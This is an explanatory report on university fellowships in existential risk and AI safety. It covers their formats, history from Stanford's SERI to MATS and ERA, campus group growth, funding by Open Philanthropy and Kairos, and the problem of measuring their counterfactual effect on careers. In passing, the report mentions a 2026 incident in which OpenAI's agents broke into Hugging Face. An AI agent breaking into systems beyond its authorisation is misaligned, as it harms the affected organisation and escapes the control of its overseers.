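# Student fellowships on existential risk and AI safety: their history, admissions and effect on careers

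## What these programmes are and how their effects can be measured

Student fellowships on existential risk and AI safety are courses and research placements that teach university students about very large dangers, especially from advanced artificial intelligence, and help some of them find work on reducing those dangers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. These programmes began to spread through universities around 2020. The early ones covered several kinds of risk, including pandemics and nuclear war, but most current ones are about AI.

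Organisers and funders count these programmes as field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training them. Many former fellows now work in AI safety, but it is much harder to determine how many of them do so because of a fellowship.

### Two things called a fellowship

The word "fellowship" covers two very different commitments. An introductory fellowship is a part-time reading and discussion course, usually unpaid and lasting several weeks, which a student group runs for other students. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes a typical one, in which about ten students meet once a week for eight weeks with two more experienced members to eat dinner and discuss the material. There is no work between meetings. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs an equivalent that, according to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, also lasts eight weeks and meets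 for two hours at a time, or sixteen hours in all.

A research fellowship is a paid, usually full-time placement of about ten to twelve weeks in which the fellow does a research project with a mentor. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a ten-week programme in Cambridge, England, with a stipend of £10,000. MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, pays $6,400 a month for twelve weeks and covers housing, meals and travel. Twelve weeks at forty hours a week is thirty times as much time as the Harvard course takes. Some research fellowships concern policy instead of computer science. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), each summer fellow at the research institute chooses a project on how governments and companies should govern AI.

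"A former AI safety fellow" may be someone who spent eight evenings talking over dinner or someone who spent a summer working on a paper, and a statistic about "fellows" means little unless the reader knows which kind it covers. Funders also use the word for support to people who run student groups. The non-profit Kairos, for example, gives organisers money and mentoring through its Pathfinder Fellowship.

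### From the club fair to a first job

Ruth, an invented student, is in her second year of computer science at an American university. In September she joins a mailing list at the club fair, and a week later she goes to the AI safety group's first meeting, partly for the food. *What's AI Alignment*, from the AI Alignment club at UC San Diego, advertises pizza and sodas along with an account of the club's introductory fellowship and research projects. This is the entry stage, and it requires only an hour of her time.

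She then applies for the introductory fellowship. At MIT the eight weeks cover where AI development is heading, the evidence for misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend), technical and policy responses, and careers in the field. Ruth likes it and applies for membership of the group. At MIT this takes a separate application of about an hour, and the group's board expects applicants to have finished the introductory course or have equivalent experience. Members get an office open day and night, computing power for experiments and weekly research discussions. There are also weekend retreats with researchers and, outside term, a bootcamp that teaches enough machine learning to reproduce published results.

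In spring Ruth does a part-time mentored project. The largest programme for this is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs students and professionals with researchers for three months of remote work, five to twenty hours a week. It does not require research experience. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects.

Ruth's next step is a summer placement. MATS (2026) closed its summer applications on 18 January, before SPAR's spring 2026 projects began on 16 February, so she would have had little to show apart from a discussion course. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* describes a nine-week programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that took applications until 12 April, by which time she could describe a project more than half done. If accepted, she would receive $10,000 and free housing. Fellows' daily work varies with the mentor, but at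 MATS most fellows settle on an independent project in the early weeks, write a research plan, meet regularly with their mentor and a research manager (a member of staff who helps when a project stalls), and present a poster at the end.

Fellows may go straight into a first job, but often they do an extension first. About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue with six to twelve more months of funded research, and ERA offers its strongest fellows six months or more. Ruth ends up at a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. She might equally have gone to a government institute or to a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

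Real students skip stages, repeat them or stop after the eighth dinner, and some move much faster than Ruth. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to found new groups, says it is "not uncommon" for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time post in six to twelve months. This claim covers only the best students, whom the initiative is trying to recruit.

### Who runs the programmes, and who pays

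Students run the clubs and introductory courses, while independent non-profits such as MATS, ERA and Kairos run research programmes. Faculty also take part in a few places. The EA Forum's entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, for example, describes a collaboration between professors and students. Frontier AI companies have also become involved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reported that a paid programme for outside researchers would begin that September. The largest funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* refers to field-building as "capacity-building". In 2026 the foundation gave Kairos $50 million for two years.

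### Why existential risk, and why mostly AI

Many of these groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. In its early years, it urged graduates of leading universities to take well-paid jobs and give the money away, for instance to buy mosquito nets. The Anchorage Daily News reported in *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) that global poverty then fell in the movement's priorities while AI rose towards the top. One reason is longtermism, the view that the interests of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. On that view, extinction is uniquely bad because it would prevent all of those people from existing. EA student groups came before most AI safety groups, and some run courses on both subjects. EA Warwick's *Reading Groups*, for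 example, offers an eight-week introduction to EA and a seven-week introduction to AI safety.

The shift towards AI was visible early at Stanford. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades, and the epidemiologist Steve Luby began to develop a first-year class on preventing human extinction. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and AI. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some worried more that an AI as clever as humans might destroy humanity. Funding and advances in AI both encouraged the shift. Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority in 2016 and later paid for student groups. Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student profiled by the Anchorage Daily News, joined the university's EA club when his main concern was animal welfare, and at first he found it hard to believe that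 AI could kill everyone. By 2022 the speed of AI progress had changed his mind, and he helped to start a campus AI safety group. Kairos finds that recent applicants often cite particular events, including the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Many people think the students' fears about AI are misplaced. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics work, argues that the movement draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. The investor Marc Andreessen objects that such fears will hold the technology back. One need not settle this dispute to ask whether the programmes change what students go on to do.

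### The measuring problem

Suppose that 100 students complete a fellowship and that three years later 40 of them work in AI safety. The organisers can truthfully advertise that 40 per cent of their fellows went on to work in the field. But if 30 of those 40 would have entered it anyway, because they had read the books, had the skills, and would have found another programme or applied for jobs, then the fellowship added ten people to the field.

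Those ten are the programme's counterfactual effect. For one participant, the counterfactual effect is the difference between what she did and what she would have done without the programme. For this group, it is 40 minus 30. Nobody can observe the 30, because all 100 students took part, and nobody can interview Ruth as she would have been had she missed the club fair.

An obvious remedy is to look at students who did not take part. Suppose that out of 100 other computer science students at the same university, 5 entered AI safety. The gap is now 35, which looks splendid and is mostly spurious. It splits into two pieces:

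40 − 5 = (40 − 30) + (30 − 5)

The first bracket is the counterfactual effect, 10. The second, 25, is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that arises because the people who apply or are admitted already differed from the rest. Students who sign up for eight weeks of discussion about AI and extinction are not a random sample of their department. Comparing participants with rejected applicants reduces this effect, since both groups were interested enough to apply. If 24 of 100 rejected applicants later entered the field, the gap between the groups would be 16, of which 10 would still be due to the programme and 6 to the organisers admitting applicants who were already more likely to enter the field.

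Even the figure of 40 may be wrong, because organisers usually learn what became of people by asking them, and not everyone answers. Suppose people with good news are more likely to reply, so that 30 of the 40 who entered the field respond but only 20 of the other 60 do. The response rate, or the share of those asked who reply, is then 50 per cent, and the survey shows 30 of 50 respondents, or 60 per cent, in AI safety. With no information about the 50 who didn't reply, the true number in the field could be anywhere from 30 to 80 of the original 100.

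BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs online courses, has published a similar example from its own work. In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, it counted 123 graduates, 37 per cent of the cohort, who were working roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen had been doing so before the course began. BlueDot judged that 20 of the remaining 105 would not have been in the field without the course, which is about a sixth of the original 123. It based this on survey answers from 2024 and the career plans that participants had described in 2022. That is more evidence than most people collect, but the result is still an informed guess about what each person would otherwise have done.

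BlueDot says that it "accelerated" the other 85, which deserves some credit. If a graduate entered the field in 2024 instead of 2026, the course did not add a career, but the field gained two years of her work. People who expect AI to advance quickly will value those years highly. However, estimating how much sooner each graduate entered the field because of the course requires judging what they would have done without it, as does estimating whether they would have entered at all.

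A great deal can hang on a single assumed number. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that does field-building itself, notes that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of those people around 10 per cent more likely to join, it reasons, the result is equivalent to nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is fine. But the 10 per cent is an illustration that nobody measured, and at 2 per cent the same sum gives about 20 careers. (In the invented fellowship, going from 30 entrants to 40 made each participant a third more likely to enter.)

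### What kinds of evidence exist

Documents can establish amounts of money and dates. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*, a grant record, lists about $6.8 million for organisers of student groups from 2022 to 2024, but it doesn't show what the students did next. Organisers' own reports contain more about the students. The founders of the Harvard AI Safety Team credit much of their early success to a semester of reading groups, weekly dinners and free copies of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. They had first-hand knowledge of the group, but they also had reason to believe that their own efforts mattered. Admissions figures show how selective a programme is, and therefore how large a selection effect to suspect. At Harvard, AISST reported over a hundred applicants a semester for its introductory course and places for around half.

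The 40 in the example comes from following up alumni. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. Follow-up doesn't have to depend on alumni responding. Kairos had an AI agent search for its past participants, then checked each result by hand. It found around 80 people in full-time roles, though such a search can miss people who leave few traces. Kairos attributes a large fraction of those careers mainly to its own programmes, partly because many of the 80 had dealt with no other organisation in the field. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because a student who found Kairos first might otherwise have found BlueDot a month later.

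Another approach is to ask people already in the field what brought them there. 80,000 Hours reports that over 60 per cent of several hundred respondents to a Coefficient Giving survey named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. In the case of the invented fellowship, such a survey would reach the 40 fellows who entered the field but not the 60 who didn't, and the 30 who would have entered anyway could honestly name the fellowship as an influence.

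Only a comparison with similar people who did not take part can show a programme's effect, and programmes rarely publish one. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed the published results of 17 programmes, including MATS, ERA, SPAR and BlueDot. It found that none had released a comparison group, a control group or a follow-up of rejected applicants.

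## How existential-risk fellowships began at universities

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine much more capable than humans might be impossible to control and could cause their extinction. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had existed at Cambridge since 2012. Both were research centres and offered little to undergraduates who had read the book and wanted to help.

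Some training existed outside degree courses. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, held a three-week summer programme for people who might do mathematical work on AI safety. In 2018 volunteers held the first AI Safety Camp, where small teams each worked on a research question. Otherwise, an interested student's best option was usually a local effective altruism (EA) group, if there was one.

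Stanford's effective altruism group had only one real organiser until 2019, according to *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (Jeyapragasan, 2021). It held occasional talks and weekly discussions that few people attended, and for a few years it gained no new committed members. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who later led the group, told 80,000 Hours that he used to skip its Sunday meetings because he had homework due on Monday and found the conversation intimidating.

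In 2019 he went to a retreat for group organisers, taking a place that another Stanford member couldn't use, and learned that the Centre for Effective Altruism paid people to run groups. He got one of its grants and spent about 40 hours a week on the group while doing a master's degree. His first introductory fellowship put 15 to 20 students into one big weekly discussion with catered food. Only one of them got more involved afterwards, which he attributes mostly to that student's friendship with an organiser. He then switched to groups of two to five students per organiser, and between one and three people a quarter went on to become highly engaged organisers. He also found that students responded much better to discussion of careers than of donations. This account is based on his own recollections of the group, whose members went on to run most of Stanford's existential-risk programme.

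### The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

Stanford professors Paul Edwards and Steve Luby came to existential risk separately. Edwards recalled in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) that Luby, whom he had never met, wrote to him before Edwards had moved from Michigan and asked whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards said yes at once. They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019, and about 100 students took it in its second year.

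Pandemics were one of the course's four main topics, but in spring 2020 Luby and Edwards did not treat COVID-19 as a global catastrophic risk. In the worst cases Luby envisioned short of extinction, humanity would lose its science and art, most people could no longer read, and there would be no hope of recovery.

Luby told The Stanford Daily that the level of interest had surprised him and Edwards. Someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", then got in touch, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also approached him. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) launched on 15 May 2020, led by Luby and Edwards, with Jeyapragasan as a student collaborator. Open Philanthropy dates its first support for SERI to December 2019, five months before the launch.

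SERI was based at the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), an established Stanford centre for security research. It first offered undergraduates a $7,500 stipend for a summer project, and Open Philanthropy agreed to fund 10 to 20 of these, for a total of $75,000 to $150,000. Applicants had to find their own mentor and write their own proposal. Scores of students applied, with ideas about nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most of all, climate change. The Stanford Daily reported that accepting every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. Even a hundred projects at $7,500 each would cost only $750,000, so either there were many more applications than "scores" suggests or the projects needed much more than a stipend.

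The second summer, in 2021, was much bigger, with 70 interns. The pandemic had moved SERI's programmes online, so it opened them to people outside Stanford. That April it held an online conference on existential risk with more than 1,000 attendees from over 50 countries. According to Jeyapragasan, he and other student organisers ran the internships and the conference almost entirely by themselves. He reckons that SERI provided a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and the long-term future that year, partly because FHI could not run its own.

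Open Philanthropy paid for most of this. Its largest grant was $1.5 million over two years for student education about global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's grant-making, dates the grant to January 2021. Luby and Edwards planned to spend it on student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and support for faculty. Open Philanthropy gave a further $210,000 for summer stipends in May 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. At the 2020 rate that would have paid 28 people, well short of 70, so SERI must have used other funds as well or paid smaller stipends. By June 2022 SERI had also received $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum entry, so roughly nine-tenths of the total came from Open Philanthropy.

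Open Philanthropy gave the $210,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) rather than to Stanford. BERI is a charity that handles money and administration for university researchers in this area. The same arrangement appears repeatedly in the history of these programmes. It let students and a few academics run a paid summer scheme without first building an organisation that could pay people.

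Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended SERI to other donors as a pipeline of future experts in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. It acknowledged that results would be slow and hard to measure, and that SERI might be one of many influences on a student's career. The endorsement was less independent than it looks, because Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and, as it disclosed, had received grants from Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge also reported that SERI's position was insecure, because Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford and depended on grants and gifts. CISAC was looking for $100,000 a year towards his salary.

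The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) continued in a more local form. In 2025, its *SERI Summer Fellowship* offered ten weeks of full-time research to Stanford students only. CISAC offered the same for summer 2026 and received at least 164 applications. The program was on campus and included a mentor, weekly seminars and a final poster. The stipend was $8,000, only $500 more than in 2020. Master's students can now apply as well as undergraduates.

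### Cambridge, Switzerland and Chicago

Founders Pledge had hoped that success at Stanford would encourage other leading universities to start their own initiatives, since administrators watch what their peers do. Students and EA organisers, rather than administrators, ended up copying the Stanford initiative.

The first was at Cambridge, where Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) and its summer fellowship during the pandemic. Jeyapragasan credits SERI with inspiring it. CERI's fellows were giving talks on their research by 2021. The 2022 round lasted ten weeks, paid £5,600 and also covered a college room, food and travel. Anyone could apply, including undergraduates from other countries, and 24 people got places.

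Cambridge also had a nearby research centre full of potential mentors, which few other universities could offer. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes how several of its researchers supervised fellows that summer. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, for example, worked on DNA synthesis screening, which means checking orders sent to DNA manufacturers for dangerous sequences. DNA made to order speeds up vaccine research but could also help someone recreate smallpox. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* explains that the organisers did not expect the summer's papers to be very important in themselves and cared more about training people whose later careers would matter.

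In 2023 the fellowship, which a student had started two or three years earlier, left CERI and became the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), with the American non-profit Rethink Priorities as its legal and financial host. Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* reports that 31 fellows came that summer, from undergraduates to early-career researchers. The course was shorter, at eight weeks, but it now had seven research managers, each responsible for four or five fellows. The EA Forum entry, which draws on Open Philanthropy's grant records, puts the foundation's support at nearly $750,000 by July 2022 and about $1.75 million by December 2023.

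The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) began in 2021 as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. At first it took only students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad. By 2023 it was open to any bachelor's, master's or doctoral student who could spend July and August in Geneva, and to anyone graduating that year, according to *Announcing the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) 2023*. Fellows received $5,500, free accommodation, a desk in a shared office and access to the United Nations library. Good Ventures records two grants for the summer fellowship, totalling $286,500. Open Philanthropy filed the grants under "growing and empowering the EA community".

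CHERI then changed its name to Pivotal Research and moved its fellowship out of Switzerland. By April 2024, the programme ran for nine weeks in London, according to the EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*.

Chicago's fellowship began under the university's EA group. The Chicago School of Existential Risk advertised it on the group's website as a full-time, 12-week summer programme for undergraduates and graduate students. The school is now the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, and unlike the other two copies it has remained part of a university. *Call for Applications* (JoNeedsSleep, 2025) invited students of any subject at any American university to apply for 10 to 20 places on a ten-week programme. The stipend was $7,500 with free campus housing, or $9,500 without it. For 2025, Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* records two grants totalling $380,800, with $244,728 going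 to the university and the rest to BERI.

### From several risks to AI

Climate change was the most popular subject among applicants to SERI's first summer. By 2021 the projects were spread more evenly across subjects. EA Forum posts listed under SERI from August to November that year include a four-part series on computing power and advanced AI, a study of nuclear espionage and its possible lessons for AI governance, and pieces on biological threats and the economics of pandemic prevention.

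Cambridge was similar. About a third of the talks at the end of CERI's 2022 programme were on AI, and the rest were on biological risk, nuclear risk, extreme climate change and miscellaneous topics. One fellow tried to estimate the danger that outbreaks of "super pests" pose to the world's food supply. Another studied how research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might affect catastrophic risks. In 2023 ERA still had fellows working on climate tipping points and American nuclear strategy.

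The Cambridge fellowship then narrowed its focus to AI. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2025* was for research on risks from frontier AI, and the programme had added "AI" to its name. For summer 2026, Existential Risk Alliance's *ERA:AI Fellowship Summer 2026* listed three tracks: AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety. Biosecurity returned that year as a separate fellowship, but only where it overlaps with AI. Nuclear war and climate change no longer had a track. Pivotal had partly narrowed its focus by 2024, when it still covered global catastrophic risks, but particularly those from AI and biotechnology.

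The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's call for 2026 gave nuclear war, pandemics, AI and environmental collapse as examples, almost the same four topics that Luby and Edwards taught in 2019. The initiative also planned its 2025 symposium around them. Chicago's early fellowship focused on AI and biosecurity, but JoNeedsSleep later also invited projects on nuclear weapons, conflict between states, weak points in critical infrastructure and migration caused by climate change.

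The two programmes that stayed inside universities kept a mixture of risks, while the two that became independent moved towards AI. Four cases are not many, but the split has a plausible explanation. A university programme draws on the professors it has, and Edwards, at Stanford, had long worked on both climate change and nuclear war. An independent programme can hire new staff and find new mentors each summer, and it has to persuade a funder each time. The funder's interests were also changing. Open Philanthropy supported SERI in 2021 under the heading of global catastrophic risks, but its 2025 grant to XLab came through a call for work on "risks from transformative AI". XLab was still inviting projects on nuclear weapons that year, so organisers could accept AI funding without dropping other risks, though the funding gave them a reason to put AI first.

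Applicants and mentors may have pushed in the same direction. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between CERI's last mixed summer and ERA's first summer, and it very likely affected what students wanted to study. The calls for applications don't show how much of the change was due to this and how much to money.

### A mentoring scheme for alignment research

The most consequential programme to come out of SERI, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS), was about AI from the beginning. "ML" stands for machine learning, and alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop started a trial of the programme in autumn 2021. They had worked on hackathons and summer research programmes for SERI, according to the ARM Fund, an AI safety grant-maker that later supported them. In *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*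 (2021), Zhang and Warlop wrote with Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that they aimed to increase the number of people working on alignment theory.

The trial had been running for six weeks when they described it on 5 December 2021. Hubinger was the only mentor. For the final exercise, he picked pieces of alignment research, mostly posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish. Each participant chose one, explained it more clearly and extended it.

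SERI's first fellowship, in 2020, required Stanford undergraduates to arrive with a mentor and a proposal. This was hard for students new to the subject, and the resulting projects were on whatever the applicants already cared about. MATS instead started with a researcher who knew which problems he wanted people to work on, and found students for him. That suited alignment theory, where few professors could have supervised a summer project and much of the work had never appeared in a journal.

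The scheme was also easy to enlarge, since adding a mentor added places. In April 2022, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Zhang, 2022) announced a second round with six mentors, including Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth. Each mentor set questions for applicants to answer. The summer part took place in Berkeley, where many alignment researchers already lived, rather than at Stanford.

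Open Philanthropy had paid for the first cohort with three grants totalling $195,000, again through BERI. It gave $1,008,127 for the second, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. This was about five times as much, and two-thirds of what SERI had received for two years of fellowships, teaching support and events. Both sets of grants came from the foundation's programme on advanced AI.

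Ryan Kidd, the first name on the 2022 announcement, came to MATS after a physics doctorate in Queensland and independent alignment research for SERI. He now runs MATS, which describes him and its chief operating officer, Christian, as co-founders. That description can be accurate even though Zhang and Warlop started the scheme, because Kidd helped to turn it into an organisation. MATS was still advertising for staff under the name SERI MATS in May 2023. It has since dropped "SERI" from its name and become an independent programme, with mentors in AI governance and security as well as alignment.

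## How AI safety groups spread across campuses, and who paid

While MATS was growing out of Stanford, students elsewhere were starting AI safety clubs or devoting part of an existing EA club to the subject. In spring 2022, nine groups ran the same course on AI alignment, at Oxford, Cambridge, MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northwestern, the University of Virginia and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. By July 2026, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group.

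The number of groups clearly grew, but it is hard to say how fast, because each count covers something different.

| Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 9 | Groups in the US, Britain and Canada that ran the shared alignment course |
| Mid-2022 | 16 | Groups known to one organiser that did significant AI safety work, including EA clubs |
| November 2022 | about 30 | The same organiser's update |
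| July 2023 | about 20 | US and European campuses where AI safety groups had appeared in the previous 18 months (Anchorage Daily News) |
| Autumn 2025 | 51 | Universities in 11 countries with an organiser in the Pathfinder Fellowship (Kairos) |
| July 2026 | 37 | Top-100 US universities with a group (AI Safety Seeding Initiative) |

The apparent drop from 30 to 20 almost certainly comes from a difference in what was counted. The 30 included EA clubs with a good deal of AI activity, while the 20 were campuses where new groups had recently appeared. The newspaper that gave the figure of 20 also reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had helped to support "dozens" of AI safety clubs in the previous year. Even the 16 is approximate, since the organiser's list has 17 names. Six of those were outside the United States, five in England and one in Canada. More than 80 universities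 around the world had EA groups at the time, so most EA groups were not yet doing much about AI.

The closest figure we have to an international count is the 51 universities in 11 countries, which includes only groups with an organiser in one programme in one semester. Pathfinder publishes testimonials from organisers at Turin, Durham, Oxford and the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, as well as Cornell and Chicago. The Seeding Initiative began with the United States because it had few staff, who knew American universities and thought the country especially important. Its 37 per cent figure therefore does not cover Britain, which had some of the earliest groups.

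Groups also disappear. New York University was on the organiser's list in 2022, and the 2023 newspaper report named it as a campus with a group. In 2026 the Seeding Initiative listed it as a priority school for finding a founder. Student clubs lose their leaders every summer, and one bad year can end them. Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* reported in September 2025 that a general AI club at Yale was down to about five members before new leaders rebuilt it. A count at one date leaves out groups that had already died, so students must have founded more groups than any of these numbers show.

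### A course that anyone could run

The nine groups shared a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Richard Ngo wrote the first version of the course in January 2021, and he was a governance researcher at OpenAI by the time the student groups took it up.

A new organiser needed very little to run the course, because the readings and a guide for discussion leaders already existed. Each leader met four to six students for an hour and a half a week over a semester, and the students read for about two and a half hours before each meeting. Students did not need a background in computer science, and those who took the course in autumn could lead a group in spring. A student with less time could spend perhaps a couple of hours advertising an online version run by the EA group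 in Cambridge, England. By contrast, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative needed two professors and a large grant.

This could work quickly. Georgia Tech's EA group started in August 2021 and ran the course for 33 people from February to April 2022. About 30 of them were new to the EA group. Afterwards about 15 planned to work in AI safety, though they had just spent a semester on the subject and some will have changed their minds. The organisers advertised widely on university mailing lists and offered a free copy of *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under human control, to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. In a 2026 news headline, Georgia Tech credited the students in its AI Safety Initiative with putting AI safety at the forefront of research.

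An AI club was also easier to promote than an EA club. A computer science student has some idea of what AI safety might mean, but "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to her degree. Georgia Tech's publicity emphasised current research in deep learning. Advice to organisers in 2022 suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of advertisements to seem more mainstream. This is ordinary marketing, but existential risk from AGI was one of the course's topics, and some students may have learned that only after signing up. Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's AI safety group, was more direct. His September 2022 email to Stanford students offered free boba tea and did not mention EA or longtermism, but it did say that failure could mean "human extinction".

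Organisers also worried that students might be more impressed by how powerful AI could become than by its dangers, and decide to build it.

### What ChatGPT and the events of 2026 changed

The organiser's count had already risen from 16 to about 30 when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT can't explain all of the growth. Harvard's group began that spring and Stanford's that summer. Alexander Davies, who founded the Harvard group, told The Harvard Crimson that he had started doing machine learning research and come across arguments that more powerful systems might be very dangerous. He wanted the intellectual community he had lacked when he first got interested.

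ChatGPT probably enlarged the audience. By March 2023 the Harvard group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship, and the Crimson reported that it had stepped up its activity as public concern grew. At Stanford, Mukobi emailed students again that spring after Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May, after another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google to warn about AI, Mukobi heard students discussing AI safety in the computer science building. By July, 100 students had completed his group's discussion courses.

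Interest was still rising long after the first shock. In September 2025, the Yale Daily News reported that membership and mailing lists had grown sharply over the previous year at Yale's AI policy group, founded in 2023, and its alignment group, founded the year before the report. Yale's general AI club, which focused on technical projects, had grown sharply too, so some of the demand was for anything to do with AI.

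Kairos says that many of its 2026 applicants trace their interest to events such as Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face incident, but it doesn't give a number. People who have to explain on a form why they care about AI safety will naturally mention something from the news, even if they would have applied anyway. Kairos also grew from three staff to 12 during the year and took on new programmes, so it was reaching more people. Both strong and weak applications increased, but strong ones increased less.

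These events explain new applicants better than they explain new groups. The Hugging Face incident became public in the second half of July, and organisers had to submit Pathfinder (2026) applications for the autumn by 28 July. Few students could have heard the news, decided to start a club and completed the hour-long form in that time. Pathfinder had also reached 51 universities the previous autumn, before either event.

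By the start of the 2026 academic year, AI safety clubs were a normal part of life on some campuses. Purdue University's *AI Safety Purdue Club* (2026), a notice from the computer science department, advertised weekly socials and three kinds of programme. VAISI's *Virginia AI Security Initiative* invited University of Virginia students to a dinner on 26 August and to separate fellowships on AI safety and AI policy. At Princeton, the columnist Josh Stiefel granted in The Daily Princetonian's *Stop sending us emails about your new AI thing* (2026) that the possible extinction of humanity was "grounds for expressing some concern", but complained that AI discussions reached students' inboxes far too often.

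### From Open Philanthropy to Kairos

Open Philanthropy at first paid student organisers itself, through its University Organizer Fellowship. The 2023 newspaper report put the most that an undergraduate leader could receive at $80,000 a year, with another $14,500 towards health insurance. A group could get as much as $100,000 annually for its expenses. These became the best-known figures about AI safety clubs, and they are misleading. An Open Philanthropy employee explained, in a comment under Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, that only a student who took a gap year to organise full time in an expensive city might get $80,000. Most organisers received much less, and nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000. As a typical example the employee gave one American group's spending:

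- about $2,800 on food at events
- about $3,000 on an annual retreat
- about $1,500 on books and other reading
- about $200 on services such as Zoom

That adds up to $7,500, the same amount the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had paid one undergraduate for the summer of 2020.

Separately from funding, Kairos, founded in mid-2024, taught new organisers how to run a group. Its Fieldbuilder Support Program matched each of them with an experienced organiser for three weeks or more of planning before the semester. Kairos says that the programme supported organisers at more than 35 universities. Open Philanthropy also funded this kind of work, and its *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records a grant of $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* dates the grant to October 2024.

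In July 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Kairos would take over the funding of AI safety groups and combine it with mentoring. Open Philanthropy said that it preferred to move its small grants programmes elsewhere when it could, and it had already passed the funding of EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. It also said that organisers had benefited from more active support than it had been able to give, and that it still considered student groups extremely valuable.

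Under the new arrangement, a group gets $500 to start, then more according to a budget that the organisers draft with their mentor. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had handled the money for several of the early summer programmes, now issues spending cards with a limit to groups that have no legal entity. Kairos promised similar funding and a similar standard for getting it. However, its announcement offered personal stipends only to selected graduate students, so the $80,000 undergraduate stipend seems to have ended. It also limited Pathfinder to groups working on AI safety or AI policy and referred EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

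By Kairos's count, the programme has since grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Some universities have more than one organiser, so this is not a count of groups. In autumn 2025 the programme had 65 organisers at 51 universities, and at that ratio 100 organisers would mean nearly 80 universities.

Joseph Kostousov started the University of Toronto's group with Pathfinder money and advice from organisers elsewhere, according to University of Toronto Economics' *Studying AI safety through student collaboration*. Its online chat server has more than 100 student participants, and the group was preparing introductory fellowships in governance and alignment. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without Kairos. João, the organiser at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, believes that without that support his group would not exist, or would have achieved about a fifth as much,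 but Pathfinder chose his testimonial for its own website.

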